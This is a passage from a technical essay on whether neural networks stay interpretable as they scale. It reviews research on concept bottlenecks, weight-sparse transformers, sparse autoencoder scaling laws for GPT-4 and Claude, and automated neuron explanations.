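Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate, so people are unlikely to accept it, however readable it is. The better goal is benign leakage, in which the model uses information missing from the list but keeps it separate from the labelled concepts, so that people can still correct those concepts.

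The definition has two conditions. Let *R* be the extra information in the representation. Sufficiency requires that

*I*(*Y*;*R*|*C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*;*X*|*C*),

so the extra information covers everything about the answer that the input reveals and the concepts don't. Localization requires that whatever a concept says about the answer stays in the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects that concept.

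To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers given after every labelled concept is set to its true value, so the inference layer has to combine correct concepts with the extra information. The penalty directly promotes sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga's explanation for why localization follows is only a hypothesis: neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a corrected concept from where the correction appears is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this hypothesis, a network with no penalty for misjudging concepts was trained while 22 of its neurons were sometimes set to true concept values. Those neurons came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of about 0.81.

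The main demonstration uses the bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. A hybrid bottleneck with 500 unnamed neurons identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck whose parts were trained separately on the 22 concepts. The two detected the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid's accuracy, but it had not helped hybrids trained without the new penalty.

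Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the stricter bottleneck shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as the 4.5 shared by two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the hybrid shared only 2.0. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the labelled concepts sensibly, but this comparison doesn't measure the combined effect of the 500 smaller weights, which could be large.

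The accuracy figures suggest that a lot of information bypasses the named concepts. The hybrid's lead of almost 26 points may come partly from the unnamed neurons making up for errors in detecting those concepts. But after a user corrected several of its concepts, the hybrid was more accurate than the strict bottleneck with all 22 correct, so the unnamed neurons must also have supplied information that the 22 concepts lack. This extra information helps a birdwatcher who wants an accurate program that accepts corrections, but the accuracy it adds should not count in a measure of what human concepts can do.

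Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This argument holds for the right answer, which may depend on something nobody labelled. It is less convincing for the model's own answer, since a strict bottleneck predicts only from its concept values, and a user can trace how each one affected the prediction. The strict model makes more mistakes, but its user can see which concepts led to them. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections less reliable on unfamiliar data, but treats the risk that a model learns misleading shortcuts as a general problem for neural networks and leaves it aside.

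Benign leakage also makes the loss gap useless as a measure of what human concepts cost. Adding *I*(*Y*;*C*) to both sides of the sufficiency condition gives

*I*(*Y*;*C*,*R*) ≈ *I*(*Y*;*C*,*X*).

The concepts and the extra information together then contain as much information about the answer as the concepts and the whole photograph do. A model that meets this condition could match its baseline with 112 concepts, with 22 or with one. It could do so at every size, whether or not human concepts become less adequate as models improve. The quantity to compare across sizes would be *I*(*Y*;*R*|*C*), which measures what the extra information adds about the answer once the concepts are known.

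## Language models trained with very few connections

Researchers can also make a model readable without giving it a list of named concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which almost all the connections between neurons are missing, then checked whether people could follow the ones that remained. These models don't have to use human concepts, so the constraint is looser than a concept bottleneck. But it applies to the whole network, while a bottleneck leaves the part that extracts the concepts opaque.

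### Removing all but the largest weights

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, nearly every weight is nonzero. Gao and colleagues' models are weight-sparse, which means most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. Each model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues hope that such a model will have too few connections to spread one concept across many neurons.

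The models learned from Python code written by other OpenAI models. To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues created 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow its name.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. The researchers switched off nodes by freezing each one at its average activation, and tried to keep as few as possible while holding the loss on the task at 0.15 nats. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%. They measured readability by the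 geometric mean of the number of edges per circuit across tasks, counting fewer edges as more readable.

### How one model closes a quotation

The quotation circuit is small enough to describe in full. It uses attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer. An attention layer computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one. It then copies a third number, the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

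When the model reads an opening quotation mark, two neurons in its first layer respond. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so its sign gives the type. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the quotation, the query is always the same positive number, so the layer attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model then predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly.

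The circuit's four main components also connect to the rest of the network, which complicates this description. Of their 41 edges, 32 play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't.

They also studied a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list within a list. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, as it did in both the full model and dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted behaviour that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. But the circuit is much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and components left out of the researchers'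 description add another 1,217. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

### What happens as the models get larger

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had a similar loss on the training text. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, which suggests that those nodes are necessary for it.

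Sparsity itself makes a model worse at predicting text, but changing the model in other ways can improve the trade-off.

| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | Higher | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Usually larger |

The most encouraging result is in the second row, where Gao and colleagues made the models wider without adding layers and improved both capability and readability. One reason is that a wider model has more places to put its nonzero weights, and their positions also store information. Specifying the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 bits per weight if there are 10 million possible places, and about 11.4 bits if there are a billion. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, which makes it easier to trace.

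So a larger model does not have to be less readable. But this result doesn't show that sparsity sacrifices less capability in larger models, because it compares sparse models with each other, and dense models also improve as they grow. As an invented example, suppose that, for circuits of a given size, a larger sparse model lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.4 nats, while its dense baseline improves from 1.3 to 1.15. The trade-off between capability and readability would improve, but the loss gap would grow from 0.2 to 0.25 nats.

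The tasks also stay the same as the models grow. A larger model may close quotations with a simpler circuit, but the harder skills that set it apart from a smaller model may need far more complicated circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

The improvement has also not continued indefinitely. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the version of the paper presented at ICML in 2026 still lists this as a challenge. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which is far behind current systems. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the work, says the findings are "no guarantee that this approach will extend to more capable systems".

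### Why sparse models take so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar capability. By comparison, running GPT-4 through a sparse autoencoder was equivalent to a tenfold reduction in training compute. If the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.15 also held for this Python code, a sparse model would have two to almost three times the excess loss of a dense model trained with the same compute.

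Much of the penalty may come from the design of current chips and have little to do with readability. In a model where 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the multiplications by weights are multiplications by zero, and current chips are bad at skipping them. The fastest circuits on a graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program that picks out scattered nonzero weights has to use the slower part. Gao and colleagues found such a program worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

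Training has further overheads. The program calculates an update for every weight, including those currently at zero, to decide which weights to keep. Many neurons also end up never activating, which wastes capacity. Better methods could reduce these overheads. But Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized chips could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight individually takes up extra space on the chip. They think it unlikely that anyone will train a frontier model this way.

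The estimate is a single range, so it doesn't show whether the penalty rises or falls with model size. It also combines wasted arithmetic with any real disadvantage of computing in a readable way, and only the second would be relevant to how much human concepts disadvantage a model.

One way to avoid the penalty is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. They changed how a sparse model represented the type of quotation mark that opened a string, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. The dense model keeps its full capability, but this early experiment covered only two tasks in a four-layer model.

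### Whether the circuits describe the model

The number of edges is a good measure of readability only if the circuit does what the full model does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks.

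But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori made up a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got it right more than 95% of the time, while the circuit for choosing the correct pronoun needed about 10. Some nodes also had one meaning in the full model and another in the circuit.

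In another test, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that mentioned one man and one woman. When both people were of the same gender, the full model still chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong one. These circuits probably used a shortcut that the full model could not have been relying on, such as choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name.

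Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues used average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori attributes this to the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training fails. Still, the result makes the apparent benefit of size less certain. A wider network gives the search more nodes to choose from, so the search might find smaller circuits even if the network's computation were no simpler.

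### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by testing single weights in the full model. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

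To test a rule *f*, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery(*f*) = 1 − (*L_f* − *L*₀)/(*L*∅ − *L*₀).

*L*₀ is the model's normal loss, *L*∅ is its loss without the weight, and *L_f* is its loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. To pass, restoring the weight where the rule applies had to undo at least 75% of the loss increase caused by removing it, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, to exclude vague rules. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on new text, first on one sample and then reliably across ten more.

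| Model | One new sample | Ten more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test widened the difference between sparse and dense models, so a lucky choice of text doesn't explain it. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since almost all the rules covered only a token and its immediate neighbours.

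A rule describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't test a series of model sizes, so their results can't show whether weights become harder to explain as models grow.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took the trained dense model GPT-2 Small, replaced each of its 48 main weight matrices with the product of two sparse ones, and then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 nats, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2, while training the other model used 2.9 billion. Both models had only about 68% fewer nonzero weights than the dense original, so the saving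 in training text may not carry over to models in which 99.9% of the weights are zero.

Another option is to keep the connections but let only a few neurons activate at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons per layer and how many could be active for each token. An AI model wrote descriptions of neurons, then used them to predict when those neurons would activate. Its predictions were correct 87% of the time for the main sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach that loss.

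They fitted the losses with the formula

*L* = 1.696 · *M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015),

where *M* is the width of the neuron layers relative to the rest of the model and *K* is the number of active neurons. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3% whatever the width, which would be a level cost in percentage terms. But the formula assumes that this percentage is constant. The measured losses differ from such a pattern by about 1% on average, a third of the effect itself, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise or fall with width.

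## Sparse dictionaries fitted to models of increasing size

Developers train most language models without any of these constraints, but researchers can still fit a sparse autoencoder to a trained model. The number of latents the autoencoder's dictionary needs gives a rough idea of how large a concept vocabulary would have to be. If more capable models need much larger dictionaries, a fixed list of human concepts may cover less and less of what they represent.

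### The TopK sparse autoencoder

The penalty on large coefficients in Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders also shrinks coefficients that ought to be large, and it controls the number of active latents only indirectly. In their 2024 tests on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues set this number, *k*, directly. Their autoencoder gives every latent a score, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

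*z* = TopK(*W_enc*(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W_dec* *z* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation vector and *b* is a learned offset. Each row of *W_enc* detects one latent, and the corresponding column of *W_dec* is that latent's direction. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². If *k* is 2 and four latents score 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the reconstruction is *b* plus 0.9 times the first direction and 0.7 times the third.

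With *k* fixed, researchers can compare small and large dictionaries whose descriptions are equally long. But large dictionaries tend to have many dead latents, which have not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some tests by Gao and colleagues. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues started each latent's detector in the same direction as its column of *W_dec*, and added a small training objective that makes dead latents reconstruct what the active ones miss. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

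### How the error falls as the dictionary grows

Gao and colleagues measured reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0.20 means that 20% of the variation is unexplained. For a dictionary of *n* latents fitted to GPT-4, they found

error(*n*, *k*) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*).

The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on *n*, so it acts as a floor. At *k* = 32, ln *k* is 3.466 and the exponent of *n* is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466, or −0.1626. The formula becomes

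error ≈ 1.49·*n*^(−0.163) + 0.20.

Halving the reducible error therefore takes 2^(1/0.1626), or about 71, times as many latents.

| Latents | Reducible error | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Beyond about 240,000 latents, the floor makes up more than half of the error. The last two rows are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train even the 16-million-latent dictionary to the standard the formula assumes. By the same formula, a dictionary with 33,732 latents, the number of labelled concepts in Guide Labs' models, would leave about 47% of the variation in GPT-4's activations unexplained.

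Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. Halving the reducible error would take 71 times as many latents, and so about 16 times as many tokens. Since compute is proportional to latents times tokens, it would take about 1,100 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the token trend to break eventually, because each latent would have less and less text to learn from. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) refines such estimates by separating the number of different activations used in training from the number of times training repeats them.

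### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also fitted dictionaries to a series of models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With *k* held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. With invented exponents of −0.20 for a small model and −0.16 for a large one, for example, halving the reducible error would take 32 times as many latents for the small model and 76 times as many for the large one.

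This is the most direct evidence that more capable models are harder to describe with a list of separate features. Part of the effect may come from keeping *k* at 32, though. A larger model's activation vectors are longer and may combine more features at once, so 32 latents might be too few. In the formula for GPT-4, raising *k* to 128 reduces the factor of 71 to about 23 and lowers the floor to 0.18, but a reader would then have to consider four times as many latents for each token.

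Anthropic found it hard to fill a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted three dictionaries to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

| Latents | Share dead | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many latents in use. Sonnet may still have had more than 12 million features, because Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and Gao and colleagues' 7% suggests that it can. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the number of features grows with the square of the length of a model's activation vectors. That would give about 67 million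 if Sonnet's vectors are as long as those of Llama-70b, an open model, but Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size. If the guess is right, a model with vectors twice as long would need a dictionary four times as large.

Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts get their own latents only in larger dictionaries. Their examples include a latent for popular tourist attractions in the smallest dictionary and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the largest. The finding fits the theory of skills, in which a growing network adds distinctions that are useful less and less often.

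A latent isn't automatically a human concept. Gao and colleagues reported that many of their latents, especially in GPT-4, responded to a mixture of things when the researchers looked at random activations instead of only the strongest. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this. Larger dictionaries also split existing features into finer versions as well as adding new ones, so the number of latents could grow much faster than the number of ideas a person would have to learn.

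### What the dictionaries leave out

The floor of 0.20 can't be a strict limit. An infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, although it would explain nothing. The floor must therefore reflect error that shrinks too slowly to notice at the sizes researchers have tried.

One possibility is noise, or other dense structure that doesn't break down into a few parts. Gao and colleagues tested the extreme case by fitting dictionaries to purely random vectors of 768 numbers. The error fell with the number of latents with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for activations of the same length from GPT-2 Small. At −0.04, halving the error takes about 34 million times as many latents, so in any practical experiment the error would seem to have reached a floor.

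Latents that are active on many tokens can still be meaningful. In GPT-2 Small, the most frequently active latent fired on about 40% of tokens and tracked position in the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than 10% of tokens are real features rather than faults of the method.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) split a dictionary's error, the part of the activation it leaves unexplained, into linear error, which a linear function of the original activation can predict, and nonlinear error, which it can't. Features that lie along straight directions but are missing from the dictionary should appear mostly in the linear error. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, larger dictionaries had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error.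 In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

The nonlinear error also seemed slightly harder to describe. When Engels and colleagues fitted a new dictionary to each part of the error, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error. A slower search for the best coefficients cut the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a poor choice of latents by the encoder probably isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error.

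Curved structures are another possible explanation. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Combinations of a few latents lie in a flat region, which fits a curved surface well only near the point where the two touch. The mismatch grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this idea on 844 published dictionaries covering every layer of the same two Gemma models. They measured how much the activations in each layer curved, and in how many directions they could vary locally. In the 9-billion-parameter model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the differences between layers in how fast error fell as dictionaries grew. Since curvature and the number of directions tend to rise together in real models, they also fitted dictionaries to 150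 artificial surfaces where the two varied independently. The number of directions mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. Dictionaries reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

This may be why larger models are harder to describe, but Zaher and colleagues tested only two models, which is too few to show that activations become more curved as models grow. Five-sixths of the way through the Gemma models, the exponents were within about 0.03 of GPT-4's at the same depth, even though GPT-4 is much more capable. The comparison is rough, because the dictionaries had different designs and the formula for Gemma had no floor, but it doesn't suggest that models become drastically harder to describe as they grow.

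Curved structures could also use up latents without adding any concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, fitted dictionaries to points on a circle and found that dozens of latents could divide it into ever smaller arcs, with each added latent reducing the error slightly. If the circle appears often enough, adding another latent to it can reduce the error more than using that latent for a rare new feature.

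They worked out when this becomes a serious problem. Suppose the *i*th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+*α*)), and giving *m* latents to one feature reduces its error to *m*^(−*β*). If *β* is less than *α*, the number of features a dictionary of *N* latents finds grows only as

*N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)).

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, for example, using ten times as many latents would increase the number of features found by a factor of only about 5.4. In one simulation of a dictionary with 100 million latents, most of the latents represented a single common curved feature, and the dictionary covered only 3 million features.

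Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real dictionaries behave this way, but some of their evidence suggests they don't. When the points on an artificial surface also varied in strength, as features in real networks seem to, the dictionaries stopped at about two latents per dimension. The researchers also looked for large groups of nearly identical latents in dictionaries fitted to a Gemma model and found few. If such groups do form in larger models, though, there would be more latents than concepts people need, because one word for the circle could replace dozens of latents.

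### How much depends on the method

A large unexplained error may come from the dictionary rather than the model. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries improved faster as they grew than the older kind did on the same activations. The exponents therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's design, and a better design might flatten the trend with model size.

Newer designs don't necessarily solve the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Each dictionary had as many latents as there were features. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. Three newer designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, found almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations.

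When a few features were common and most were rare, which is more realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Every feature in this test was a straight direction, the kind a sparse autoencoder should be able to find. A sparse autoencoder's failure to find a feature in a capable model is therefore weak evidence that the feature is alien or too complicated for people to understand.

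One weakness of sparse autoencoders is the encoder, which has to choose the latents in a single step. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares them with methods that search for the best coefficients separately for each input. The search methods did almost as well on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, while the autoencoders did much worse on unfamiliar data however many latents they had. But the search becomes much slower with more than about 10,000 latents, and the dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude are many times larger than that.

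### Dictionaries for random networks

A dictionary can also score well without capturing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted TopK dictionaries to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They then had a language model describe a sample of latents and tested how well each description identified the tokens that activated its latent.

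The latents of trained and random networks often got similar scores. The trained network had a clear advantage at 70 million parameters but a smaller one at 6.9 billion. Scores also rose with model size for the random networks, so a study that found more readable latents in larger models could be measuring an effect of size alone, perhaps because larger networks were given larger dictionaries, whose latents were more specific. Without a random network of each size for comparison, such a trend is weak evidence about whether capable models learn more human concepts.

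A likely explanation is that text already consists of rare, recognisable pieces, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Heap and colleagues destroyed this structure by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

However, a latent in a random network usually responded to only one or a few tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The standard score mostly does not reflect this difference, because a description like "the word *bridge*" is as easy to check as a description of a more abstract idea, and often easier.

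Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on trained models with partly random dictionaries. In some, they fixed either the detectors or the directions at random values. In others, they let each direction move only a limited distance from a random starting point. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing specific facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

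The limited-movement version is a weaker control than it sounds, because the dictionary could still learn a great deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in the smaller Gemma model, whose activation vectors contain 2,304 numbers. The results are good evidence that the usual scores are not enough to validate a dictionary, but not that trained dictionaries contain only noise.

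### From reconstruction error to performance

Reconstruction error counts every direction in the activations equally, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and little or not at all on others. Gao and colleagues found that, for TopK dictionaries of different sizes at the same *k*, a lower error reliably meant a smaller increase in the model's loss. But the relationship changed with the method and the layer. In GPT-2 Small, the final layers were easier to reconstruct than some earlier ones, yet replacing their activations with the reconstruction harmed the predictions more. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how much capability each of two models of different sizes would lose.

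The reconstruction, which raised GPT-4's loss as much as a tenfold cut in training compute would, still included latents that nobody can interpret. Gao and colleagues ran a stricter test on GPT-2 Small, measuring how well the model performed when it could use only what the descriptions of latents captured. A program described each latent by short patterns of tokens, with gaps that any token could fill. They used these patterns to predict each latent's activation, turned the predictions back into an activation vector, and passed it to the rest of the model.

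The result was better than an explanation based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the loss was lower for larger dictionaries with fewer active latents. This test comes much closer to measuring how much capability a model loses when it is limited to human concepts, because anything the descriptions missed made the predictions worse. But it covered only one small model, and simple token patterns can't describe an idea like sarcasm. Running it across the GPT-4 family, with descriptions in ordinary language, would show whether larger models lose more when limited to what people can describe.

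## Whether single neurons and features stay explainable as models grow

Short token patterns can't describe everything a neuron or latent responds to. A language model can instead write a description in ordinary English, which researchers can test for accuracy. In 2023, such tests suggested that neurons were harder to explain in larger language models. Several studies from late 2026 report more encouraging results for single neurons, but larger models also have far more neurons to explain.

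### Scoring a written description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out the method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a few passages that strongly activated one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, along with the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only this description to predict the neuron's activation at each token in some passages. The explanation score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

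Suppose the description is "red things" and the passage has five tokens (the numbers are invented).

| | the | cardinal | ate | ripe | cherries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Guess | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If *aᵢ* is the real activation at token *i*, *sᵢ* is the guess, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages, the score is

Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²).

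Here the score is 60/√(72 × 70), or about 0.85. A perfect match would score 1, and the wrong guess for "ripe" accounts for most of the difference. Guesses unrelated to the real activations would score about 0. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation that the guesses account for, so a score of 0.7 means they account for about half.

A neuron that has a simple description can still get a low score, because the explainer may miss the description or the guesser may misapply it. Bills and colleagues found that more capable explainers got higher scores on the same neurons, so the score partly measures the explainer's ability.

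### The early results

Bills and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had a description that scored above 0.7 when the test mixed strongly activating passages with random ones. With random passages alone, the share was 0.2%. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly. When the researchers applied the method to other models, the average score was lower for neurons in larger models.

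This was the first direct evidence that larger language models are harder to explain neuron by neuron. But the explainer stayed the same while the subject models grew. A developer with a stronger model also has a stronger explainer, so the quality of explanations might decline less in practice.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested image models with human judges in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants looked at images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. They didn't have to name anything, so a unit could score well even if nobody had a word for what it detected.

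The researchers collected more than 120,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, some trained on about 1.3 million images and others on hundreds of millions. Neither a larger model nor more training data made the units easier to predict. No model had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, and the newest models seemed to do worse.

### Old architectures and weak tools

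Goodfire's October 2026 essay focuses on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now blames its bleak results on weak tools and older models. Flaws in InceptionV1's design also overloaded its later layers. When researchers first studied the network, they found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata rates 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable in a version with standard design improvements but the same model size and training data.

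Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A single neuron covers many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while separate neurons respond to specific kinds in the larger ones. The readability of the smaller versions doesn't fit the early part of Olah's curve, which predicts that small networks rely on confused approximations of concepts.

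These results are consistent with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that size alone makes no difference, but the two studies' conclusions differ on whether newer designs are more readable. Zimmermann and colleagues' test was stricter, because participants had to make predictions that could be wrong, whereas the essay's evidence is largely its author's judgement of what is readable. Running their test on the improved network would be a good way to settle this.

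The essay also explains why neurons can look more mixed than they are. The best-known example in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also describes neurons in language models that respond to more things as training goes on. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who didn't know this history, the neuron would seem to mix unrelated things.

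Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the cut-off below which activations are ignored. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines and voyages in general. Whether it has one job or several depends on the cut-off and on what someone considers a single job.

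The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so together they don't show a fiftyfold improvement. The first is the share of neurons with a description that passed a numerical test, and the second is an estimate of how many poles have one main job. The subject models and the tools also differ. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but it doesn't repeat the 2023 measurement on a series of models.

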